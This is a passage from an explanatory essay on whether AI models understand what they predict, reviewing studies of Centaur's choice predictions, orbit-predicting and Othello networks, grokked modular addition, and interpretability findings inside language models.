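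The gap between judging and listing probably arises because a model writes its list from left to right in one pass. It has to decide which word to write next and when to stop, without going back to check the words it has passed over. Most people would also miss a few words if they had to call out the list without a second look. Letting a model reason first nearly closed the gap in this task. For GPT-5.1, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.01. A failure that a little reasoning removes is weak evidence that the model didn't understand the rule.

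Reasoning helped less when the models wrote tests for computer programs, where there is no short rule to restate. Models that were good at judging whether a program was correct (scores of 0.74 to 0.90) wrote tests that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. The models had often invented requirements that were not in the specification. With reasoning, a Claude Opus model's gap fell from 0.27 to 0.10, but GPT-5.1 did not improve.

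When the researchers kept a model's test inputs but replaced its expected outputs with those of a program known to be correct, the tests caught 94% of wrong programs. So the models could choose inputs that reveal mistakes, but went wrong when working out the correct outputs.

When the researchers planted errors in answer keys, models found answers that did not belong six to seven times as often as they noticed that an answer was missing. Missing answers can do harm in reinforcement learning, where a model is penalized for a correct answer that is not in the key. Training with a model-written key lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points in a task with exactly checkable answers. It lowered accuracy by 18.5 points in a task about synonyms, but the reference there was a dictionary database that itself omits some synonyms.

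### Predicting choices without the instructions

A pupil who understands multiplication can still answer when the question changes from 7 × 8 to 7 × 13. Another test is to remove the question. If the answers hardly change, they probably did not depend on it. Researchers have tried this with Centaur, a model meant to predict what people do in psychological experiments. Its makers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than models psychologists had designed for particular experiments.

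Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on the four tasks where it had done best. In one task, participants decide which trees to plant in two gardens. The text first gives the instructions and then records each round: how leafy and branchy the tree was, which key the participant pressed, and how many points each choice was worth. Liu and Ding altered this text in three ways. They removed the instructions, or removed everything except the sequence of keys, or replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes the order as "Please choose option A", but the paper's wording concerns the letter J.)

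Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised psychological models on all four tasks when it had no instructions or misleading ones. With only the sequence of keys, it did so on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. They also report that it did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was using some of what they had removed.

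The order to answer "J" is a less convincing test than it seems. Centaur's task is to predict a particular person's choices, and the record after the order shows that person pressing different keys in different rounds. One could reasonably conclude that the participant was ignoring the order. Removing the instructions also takes away little information, because a reader can work out most of the task from the record of trees, keys and points. The best evidence for Liu and Ding's view comes from giving Centaur only the sequence of keys. People have habits, such as repeating a choice or alternating, and a model can use these to predict the next key without using any information about the trees. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, likewise found that much of Centaur's advantage came from such patterns, and that it did poorly on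 some other tasks when they removed the history of choices.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, carried out a much broader test, although not on Centaur itself. They trained smaller models on the same data and removed parts of the text in 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's predictive information remained after each change:

*R* = (ln *k* − *L*<sub>altered</sub>) / (ln *k* − *L*<sub>original</sub>).

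Here *L* is the average penalty −log *p* for the choices people made, and ln *k* is the penalty for guessing evenly among *k* options. With two options, that penalty is 0.69. If a model's penalty is 0.40 with the instructions and 0.45 without them, *R* is 0.24/0.29, so the model has kept about 83% of its information.

| What the models received | *R*, average of eight models |
|---|---|
| The original text | 1.00 |
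| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" in place of what people saw and the results | −0.12 |
| Only past choices and the available options | −0.26 |

Losing the instructions made little difference, as Liu and Ding had found, but the models could no longer predict once they lost the details of what people saw and how many points they won. This is strong evidence against the idea that such models generally need only the sequence of choices, and Oh and Gobet point out that Xie and Zhu had found choices sufficient in just two tasks. However, a model that merely lacks information should do no worse than guess evenly. These models did worse, so the vague phrases must also have misled them, and the strangeness of the text may explain part of the loss.

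The models also distinguished experiments where the order of rounds matters from those where it does not. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects, and shuffling the earlier rounds hardly affected the models' predictions. In another, each offer of money depended on the participant's previous answer, and shuffling the rounds changed the predictions.

The models differed much more on new experiments than on familiar ones. On experiments like those in their training data, eight models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters had penalties between 0.51 and 0.54. On 18 new experiments, the penalties ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, and the larger models were clearly better. Only three of the fourteen models that Oh and Gobet trained did better on the new experiments than the best model without any training on human choices. A small model can therefore match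 a large one on familiar experiments while having learnt much less that applies to new ones.

A model that uses all the right information may still not make choices in the same way people do. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that other language models could predict people's choices about as well as Centaur on a well-known learning task, in some cases with no significant difference. Nobody had fine-tuned those models on the task, although they received a description of its structure. Da Pelo and colleagues warn against assuming that a model and a person who make the same choices reached them in the same way. Oh and Gobet agree, and say that their own models explain nothing about how a choice is made. They propose using the models to estimate how predictable people are in an experiment, so that psychologists can see how much their own theories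 leave unexplained.

Understanding a task better may even make a model worse at predicting people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, report that the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant consistently makes its behaviour less human-like. Earlier research had found that newer models with more of this training tend to show fewer human-like biases and make more rational choices. Centaur's accuracy measures how well it predicts people, including their mistakes, not how well it performs their tasks.

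Centaur's makers, several of whom also wrote that paper, did not answer Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's findings before its article appeared. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that testing four tasks did not refute the wider programme but did shift the burden of proof.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026), which three of Centaur's makers later worked on, accepts that Centaur differs from people in some respects. The researchers had an automated system invent theories of how people choose between two products, using Centaur in place of human participants, and then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people. The best theory had an average squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for two standard theories, and 0.018 for theories the system had developed from those people's own choices.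 Jagadish and colleagues argue that Centaur only had to be accurate enough to show which of two theories was better. The product task was close to Centaur's training data. Citing Liu and Ding, they warn that Centaur's errors should matter more in experiments further from that data, and they recommend going back to human participants for those.

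## Predicting correctly without knowing the law

Centaur predicts people's choices without explaining them, and for most of the seventeenth century astronomers could do much the same with planets. Tycho Brahe spent decades recording the planets' positions. Johannes Kepler used those records to find that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and that planets with larger orbits have longer years, according to a fixed rule. As *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) points out, astronomers could then replace a thick book of coordinates with a few numbers for each planet, such as the size of its ellipse and how far it departs from a circle. Isaac Newton later derived these patterns from his laws of motion and a force of gravity that weakens with the square of distance.

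If *T* is a planet's year in earth years and *a* is the size of its orbit compared with the earth's, Kepler's rule is *T*² = *a*³. For Mars, *a* is 1.524, so its year is 1.88 of ours. Newton's theory gives *T*² = *a*³/*M*, where *M* is the mass of the star compared with the sun's. The two formulas give the same year for every planet of the sun, because *M* is then 1. But a planet at the earth's distance from a star twice as heavy as the sun would have a year of 1/√2 earth years, or about 258 days. Nobody could work that out from Kepler's formula, because it doesn't include the star's mass. In Grimm's terms, Newton's theory makes the mass a variable that can take values nobody has observed.

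### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) devised a way to test whether a network that predicts well has also learned a particular world model, an internal representation of a domain's states and rules from which its data could be derived. The test examines the network's inductive bias, the kind of rule a learner tends to adopt when several fit its data. For example, one child who sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 might continue with 16, by doubling, and another with 14, by adding 2, then 4, then 6. Both answers fit the numbers, and each shows what kind of rule the child favours. A network that has learned a world model should tend to adopt rules that depend on the states in that model.

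The test, which they call an inductive bias probe, has four steps:

1. Choose a world model, which determines which inputs lead to the same state.
2. Make a small dataset that fits it, by giving each state the label 0 or 1 at random and giving every input the label of its state.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the trained network on this dataset, and record what it predicts for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels, and compare the predictions across all the datasets.

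Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The labels mean nothing in themselves. What matters is whether the network carries a label over from one input to others in the same state. The probe measures this with two scores, one for respecting state (R-IB) and one for distinguishing states (D-IB):

R-IB = *P*(same prediction, given the same state)

D-IB = 1 − *P*(same prediction, given different states).

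According to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares the simplest test to a frog on a row of lily pads, which calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves. The network receives only the calls, and the state is the pad the frog is on. Suppose there are two pads and the frog starts on pad 1. "Stay" and "right, left" both leave it there, while "right" and "right, stay" leave it on pad 2. Now imagine a learner that ignores "left", and so treats every sequence containing "right" as ending on pad 2. With each of the four possible labellings, it makes these predictions:

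| Labels of pads 1 and 2 | "Stay" (pad 1) | "Right, left" (pad 1) | "Right" (pad 2) | "Right, stay" (pad 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two pairs of inputs are in the same state, which makes eight comparisons over the four datasets. The predictions agree in six of them, so R-IB is 6/8, or 0.75. Four pairs are in different states, which makes sixteen comparisons. The predictions agree in twelve, so D-IB is 1 − 12/16, or 0.25. A perfect learner would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, because random labels give the two pads the same value half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, so this learner would score 0.5 on each.

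Neither score is enough alone, because a learner that always answers 0 gets a perfect R-IB and one that answers at random gets a perfect D-IB.

### Lily pads and Othello

Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network to predict the frog's next call. The networks scored well on the probe with two pads, and worse as the number rose to five. With five pads, the transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, had an R-IB of 0.48 and a D-IB of 0.68. The best network, an older type called an LSTM, had 0.78 and 0.92. Each network's top prediction was legal every time, but this is easy to achieve because the frog may always stay where it is.

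In the harder case of Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a network receives only the list of squares they chose. After training on 20 million games, the transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. Vafa and colleagues compared the trained networks with untrained ones of the same design on the probe and on new tasks, such as predicting which player had more discs.

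| Network | Trained on Othello games | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy at telling who has more discs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | No | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% |
| Transformer | Yes | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% |
| RNN (an older type) | No | 0.23 | 0.99 | 75.5% |
| RNN | Yes | 0.63 | 0.80 | 79.2% |

Training on 20 million games did not improve the transformer's performance on the probe. It did make the transformer much better at counting discs, so it had clearly learned something about the board.

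Vafa and colleagues argue that networks with better probe scores do better on new tasks, and they report correlations with accuracy of between 0.48 and 0.96. But they leave out the sign of the correlations, which is negative according to their own tables. They combine the two probe scores as R-IB/(1 − D-IB), which gives high values to networks that answer almost at random, because their D-IB is close to 1. The untrained RNN has the best value of the ten networks (22.8), although it was the worst at judging who held more of the edge squares (81.6%). The trained transformer was the best at that task (99.6%) but has a value of only 1.9. The Othello scores are therefore weak evidence that a network knows little about the board.

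Different Othello positions can allow the same legal moves, and a network that has to predict only the next move has less need to distinguish them. The trained transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of positions with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the incorrect boards often had the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks seem to have learned mainly what they needed for their original task, though researchers who examine the internal workings of Othello networks have found more information about the board there than this test would suggest.

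### Orbits without gravity

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They recorded the positions of the sun and planets at intervals of a week or six months, and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. A transformer with 109 million parameters then learned to predict the next position, much as a language model learns to predict the next word.

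The network learned to predict orbits very well, at least matching what Kepler had achieved. In systems it had never seen, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had guessed that the planet would stay still. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its error was still about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues then applied the probe, using labels that depended on the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. In Newton's theory, these quantities determine how the bodies will move relative to each other. The fine-tuned networks often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

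They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions were poor, and many of the predicted forces did not point towards the sun. To find out what law its predictions implied, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law is *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of the predictions, and three of the formulas did not include the distance. One of the five was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and another was *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁).

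Heavy and light planets follow the same path around a star, so the network could not have worked out a planet's mass from its positions, and positions alone were not enough to predict the force. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the visible motion, and still got a wrong law, *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*<sup>*r*</sup>. Given the true states, a simple method that averaged the forces in the two most similar known cases did well enough for the program to recover Newton's law in all five samples.

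The strange formulas are good evidence that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but not that the network contained five other laws. A program that must fit a short formula to scattered predictions, and may use sines and cosines, will return an odd formula, and a different one for each sample.

A person who gave positions this accurately but got the forces so wrong would puzzle us, as does someone who defines a haiku perfectly and then misjudges one. The taxi model with the impossible streets is a similar case. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* reports that its directions around Manhattan were accurate 99% of the time.

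Newton's law appears many times in the training data of general-purpose language models, so Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the task on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each prompt, they listed 450 positions of a planet, gave the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the rest. They called the force values "outcomes" and did not mention force. Multiplying each known outcome by the square of the distance would have given the same number every time, but the models' predictions were mostly poor. The models had to recognise a familiar law without its name, which Feynman's students failed to do by the bay. But the test covered only five solar systems and used models from 2025.

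Newer models have had trouble with unfamiliar laws. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) described invented worlds in everyday language to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to infer the rules, write them out precisely and predict what would happen in new situations. They passed 6 of 15 trials in a world where force produces speed instead of acceleration, and they did equally well with Aristotle's physics. In a more complicated world with four sets of invented laws, they passed none. They almost never got the direction of a change wrong there, but often got its size wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. When Zhang asked the models to review their work, they reported no errors in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained one.

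### A hundred positions or two

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had not learned about gravity, starting with the 7,000 bins. The network receives each bin as it would a word, as an arbitrary token with a list of 768 random starting values. At first, therefore, bin 3,500 is no more like bin 3,501 than like bin 12, and the network has to learn from its data which bins are neighbours. To check how well it had done so, Liu and colleagues looked for a weighted sum of the 768 values that would put the bins in order. The fit had an *R*² of about 0.86, where 1 means that the sum gives every position exactly and 0 means that it is useless. When positions were read this way, the points of a circular orbit formed four blurred clumps. A network that represents positions so imprecisely would have difficulty calculating the distance between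 objects, let alone the inverse square of that distance.

In smaller experiments with a point moving back and forth along a line, the error in this map followed a simple formula:

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*<sup>1.33</sup>/*D*<sup>1.15</sup>,

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Finer bins record positions more precisely but make it harder for the network to learn how they are arranged.

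Liu and colleagues then gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so it did not need to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. The network bases later predictions on its earlier ones, so small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, the network predicted orbits better than any network that used bins, regardless of the amount of data.

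The model still did not predict orbits the way Newton did. When Liu and colleagues gave it 100 past positions, they could read the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse from its internal values almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998), but the forces less well (about 0.9). When they gave it only the last two, they could read the forces almost perfectly (0.999), but the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

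The reason is that Newton's laws let one calculate the next position from the last two:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)².

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a star at (0, 0). In Liu and colleagues' units, gravity accelerates it towards the star at a rate of 1, and the time step is 0.2. The planet is now at (1, 0) and was previously at (0.980, −0.199). Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity moves it 1 × 0.2², or 0.04, towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network given only two positions has to work out the 0.04 shift, while one given a hundred can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

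The network with the longer view also predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the two networks by their predictions would have picked the one that worked like Kepler. Another predictive network, in *JEPA-Anything* (2026), learned from simulated orbits without any physical labels. Its internal frequencies followed Kepler's rule relating a planet's year to the size of its orbit, with an exponent of −1.4991 where the exact value is −1.5. The match is remarkably close, but the network recovered Kepler's rule rather than Newton's law.

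Liu and colleagues show that learning from data does not inevitably lead to this failure, since much the same kind of network learned to represent forces after a few general changes. However, the researchers knew in advance from Newton's laws that two positions would be enough, and their simulated star always had the same mass. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly its star pulls on it. The network learned Newton's force for that one star, but because it was limited to two positions, it could not have predicted orbits around stars of different masses.

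Whether the network that fits ellipses understands orbits depends on the account of understanding. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) holds that a system understands something if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable predictions. By that standard, both networks understand orbits to some degree. Freeborn thinks neural networks often understand in this sense, but through fragments that each work locally rather than a few principles that work everywhere. Grimm would presumably require more than ellipses, since a planet's next position depends on gravity in a way that it doesn't depend on the shape of its past orbit.

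### Whether fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge

Fine-tuning changes a network, so the network that gave the bad forces was not quite the one that had predicted the orbits. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the test destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the network, and trained only a weighted sum of its internal values to give the force. In 50 tests under unfamiliar conditions, this sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. When they fine-tuned the whole network, as Vafa and colleagues had done, the correlation was 0.05. For Jupiter it was about −0.9, as if the sun were pushing the planet away.

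They think the fine-tuning data were too narrow. Every star in their copy of the data had the same mass, and the fine-tuned network had lost some of its information about speed and distance but kept its information about mass.

This is a serious objection, and the weighted sum alone does not explain the correlation of 0.91, because it reached only 0.45 when it used the raw positions. But the predicted forces were still wrong by about a quarter on average, and for Venus the correlation fell to about 0.4. When Internò and colleagues looked for a formula behind the predictions, the best one combined 0.1/*r*² with a leftover sine term. In another, the force grew with distance. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an *R*² of about 0.83, not far from the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues found in their ellipse-fitting network. The network probably represented forces approximately, without representing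 Newton's law.

Researchers can also find information in a network that the network does not use, which is partly why Vafa and colleagues chose to test behaviour. Feynman's students, too, had memorised Brewster's law but did not use it. On an ability-based account of understanding, the orbit network's failure to use the information it had in a new task counts against it, even if gentler training would have helped. On a model-based account, the result from the unaltered network matters more.

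Fine-tuning does not always have such a drastic effect. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the 7,000 bins and fine-tuned their networks on 25 true forces for each orbit. They scored the direction of the predicted forces on a scale where 1 is exactly right and 0 is at right angles. A plain network scored 0.337. Another scored 0.544 after learning positions relative to the star and how each body's representation changes from one moment to the next. When the star's mass doubled, the scores fell to 0.271 and 0.413. These scores come from a single training run of each network and measure only direction. A heavier star pulls harder but in the same direction, so the scores don't show whether either network had learned how force depends on mass.

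A test that requires no fine-tuning is to change the cause and see whether the predictions change correctly. *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026) did this by reversing gravity, so that bodies repelled one another. A transformer without built-in physics kept predicting the wrong kind of motion. A model designed to treat the strength of gravity as a separate factor predicted the reversed motion with very little error. But a network without that design also succeeded if its training data had included both attractive and repulsive gravity. It needed examples in which gravity had changed, and there were no such examples in Brahe's records of planets circling a single sun.

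## What the inside of a language model shows

Reversing gravity can show that a network has learned orbits without learning what causes them. But in some subjects a machine could store the answer to every possible question, so changing the question would not show whether it had learned more than the answers. One such subject is addition modulo 113, which uses the whole numbers from 0 to 112. One adds two numbers as usual and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13. There are only 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible questions, so a table of all the answers would easily fit on a memory stick, unlike Block's table of conversations. A program that adds would give exactly the same answers as the table, so one can find out which of the two a machine contains only by looking inside.

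The neuroscientist David Marr held that a full account of any system that processes information must cover the problem it solves, the procedure it follows and the physical material that carries it out. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) applies this to language models. Engineers choose a model's training task, know how its chips work and can list every multiplication it does. But they can't tell from the list what procedure the multiplications amount to, because an automatic process set the numbers the model multiplies by. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out that procedure.

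### From a table to a rule

The clearest case is a very small transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained it on 30% of the questions in addition modulo 113, about 3,800 of them, and kept the rest for testing. The network received each number as an arbitrary token, so at first it had no information that 56 comes after 55. It soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on the others, like the pupil who has memorised her tables up to 12 × 12. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

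Nanda and colleagues examined the inside of the trained network and found that it represents numbers as angles. On a circle divided into 113 equal steps, 55 is an angle of about 175 degrees and 71 is about 226. Their sum is 401 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41 degrees, the angle for 13. Since a full turn leads back to the same point on the circle, adding the angles removes the 113 without a separate subtraction.

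The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which give a point's horizontal and vertical position on the circle. It combines two numbers *a* and *b* using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and *k* is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle. The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score, which is roughly

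score(*c*) = the sum of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over several values of *k*.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at zero or any whole number of turns. For *c* = 13, 55 + 71 − 13 is 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns for every *k*. With *k* = 1 alone, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1 to separate them reliably. The network used *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five cosines count equally, 13 scores 5 and 14 scores about −2.

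The evidence for this method is unusually good. The values that represent the 113 numbers rise and fall in regular waves, almost entirely at the frequencies the formula needs, and the formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with simple wave formulas, and the network's penalty rose by only 3%. When they removed everything from the scores except the five frequencies, the penalty fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines, the penalty rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 for guessing evenly among 113 answers. These interventions are stronger evidence than the waves, because a network might contain a pattern that doesn't affect its answers.

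Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could trace when the network had developed it. The network had memorised its training questions by about the 1,400th pass. Until about the 9,400th, it kept answering them correctly and doing badly on new ones, so an examiner would have noticed no change. But when the researchers removed the five frequencies at different points in this period, later removals did more harm to the network's answers to the training questions. The network was switching from memory to calculation on questions it could already answer. Its performance on new questions jumped afterwards, while it was losing what it had memorised.

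A network that already predicts its training answers perfectly gains little by learning a rule for them. This network learned the rule because of weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the network's adjustable numbers. Weight decay favours the rule because it needs smaller numbers than the memorised answers do. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never moved beyond memorising. With more training questions, the delay disappeared, and the network improved on the training questions and new ones at the same time.

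*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in a network that answers with images. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which networks trained with different settings learned different methods, so a network's answers alone would not show which method it uses.

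On a model-based account, the network understands something, because it represents how each answer depends on the two numbers. But this understanding is very narrow. Nothing connects its token for 13 with thirteen apples, and it can't explain its answers. It resembles the pupil who does long multiplication by a rule she can't justify, except that its rule also reflects why the answers are right.

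### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz use such findings to distinguish three kinds of understanding in language models. They start from the idea, shared by Kvanvig and Grimm, that understanding means grasping connections.

Conceptual understanding connects the many ways one thing can appear. It requires a feature, which is usually a direction among the values inside the network. This direction is a weighted sum of those values that is high when the thing is present and low when it is not. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the bridge's name, to descriptions of it in several languages and to pictures of it, and nothing else activated it as strongly. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and someone asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the bridge.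 This shows that the feature affects what the model writes as well as responding to mentions of the bridge.

In what Beckmann and Queloz call state-of-the-world understanding, a model connects features with one another, as when its weights link the bridge to San Francisco. Such understanding can also require the model to keep track of a changing situation. Their main example is Othello, in which a player traps the opponent's discs in a straight line between a newly placed disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour and may change again later, so a list of moves does not directly show what is on the board.

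*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network that learned from such lists without receiving the rules. The researchers left every game that began with the move C5, about a quarter of all possible games, out of the training data, and the network still predicted legal moves in them. They also trained probes to read the board from the network's internal values. Probes that used simple weighted sums did poorly, but more complicated ones got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong. A sceptic could reply that one can also find jet streams in a climate model that has no variable for them, and nobody would say the model understands jet streams.

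The board is easier to read than this suggests. The first probes looked for black and white discs. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) looked instead for discs belonging to the player about to move and to the opponent, and recovered the board almost perfectly with simple weighted sums. Storing the board this way makes sense because the rules are the same for both players.

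The best evidence again comes from interventions. When researchers changed the internal values for one disc from black to white, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, although the list of moves it was given had not changed. The network was therefore using its representation of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) examined several other language models, which according to Beckmann and Queloz had developed strikingly similar representations. Vafa and colleagues found that their fine-tuned networks often confused boards that allowed the same moves. Their finding is compatible with these results, because a network may use its representation of the board to choose a move and still fail to use it in a new task.

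Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule. It requires a circuit, a part of the network that carries out a reusable procedure. An example is the network that learned addition modulo 113. Beckmann and Queloz describe its development as a transition from rote memorisation to understanding.

### Shortcuts beside rules

Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix of mechanisms", in which good procedures operate alongside memorised passages and crude shortcuts. Even the Othello network has rules of thumb, such as one that updates certain squares only when someone plays A4 and particular neighbours are occupied. It also appears to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because shortcuts need less computation when few moves remain.

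Addition in Claude 3.5 is an example of this mixture. To add 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the total is about 92, while others compute that it ends in 5 and that its last two digits are 95. The model combines these results to produce the answer. None of these mechanisms is quite the method children learn at school, though a careful person might check a sum in a similar way.

Researchers found a circuit that follows the form of a logical argument, regardless of its subject. Other mechanisms respond to whether the statements sound plausible and can override this circuit, so a model is less likely to accept a valid argument whose premises are absurd. Anyone who tested the model only on sensible arguments would overestimate how much it relied on logic.

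In another experiment, researchers removed the weights that each matter for only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting passages and answering factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given. Recitation and reasoning therefore seem to depend on partly different weights.

Beckmann and Queloz think the mixture undermines trust in a model even when it contains a good rule, because success on a test does not show which mechanism produced it. But the pupil who can multiply also relies on memory, so the mixture alone is not a defect. She can overrule her memory when the table she learned was misprinted, but Beckmann and Queloz see little sign of any central control that would do this in a language model. Their examples mostly come from small networks and from models no newer than Claude 3.5, and reasoning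 at length before answering may supply some of this control. In the potemkin experiments, the models that reasoned this way contradicted themselves far less.

### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked inside eleven language models for distinctions between likely, unlikely, impossible and nonsensical events. For example, people commonly chill a drink with ice and less commonly with snow, but chilling it with fire is impossible, and chilling it with yesterday makes no sense. A model that learned only which words tend to go together might not distinguish these cases reliably, because the internet is full of fantasy and unlikely events.

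Researchers gave language models pairs of sentences from different categories, such as one about baking a cake inside a freezer and one about baking it inside a sigh. They recorded each model's internal values at the full stop, subtracted one sentence's values from the other's, and averaged the differences over many pairs to get a direction for each pair of categories. To classify two new sentences, they checked which sentence's values lay further along that direction. The method worked better in models with at least two billion parameters than in smaller ones.

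A simpler method is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences. In the larger models, the directions did at least as well as this method for every pair of categories tested, and sometimes much better. *Shades of Zero* (2025), the source of many of the sentences, found that probability also separates the four categories on average. But related words can make a nonsensical sentence more probable. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is nonsense made of related words, while research funded by a traveler is only unusual. Unlike the directions, probability systematically failed on pairs like this. The directions also distinguished a teacher buying a laptop from a laptop buying a teacher, even though the words are identical.

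Lepori and colleagues then used the directions to predict how many people would call an event possible. These figures are for Gemma 2 9B and someone who is about to stay awake for a certain time:

| Time awake | People who called it possible | Prediction from internal directions | Prediction from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

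The sentences differ by one word, and their probabilities hardly help. The directions reflect something about how long a person can go without sleep, including that people are unsure about five days.

During training, the directions that pick out nonsense appeared first, and the one that separates the improbable from the impossible appeared last. Young children also find that distinction hard. It is less clear that the models use these directions than that the Othello network uses its own. When Lepori and colleagues pushed one model towards nonsense, its output described someone fixing a car with a smile, but pushing it towards the impossible produced "new car" and "laser". They describe this evidence as preliminary.

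### The cameraman and the director

It is easy to tell who did what in the example of the laptop and the teacher, because laptops don't buy things. It is harder when either party could have done it. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) tested the harder case in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* by comparing language models with the human brain. Thirty people read 108 sentences in a scanner, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Another sentence used the same words to say that the director brought the cameraman to the equipment.

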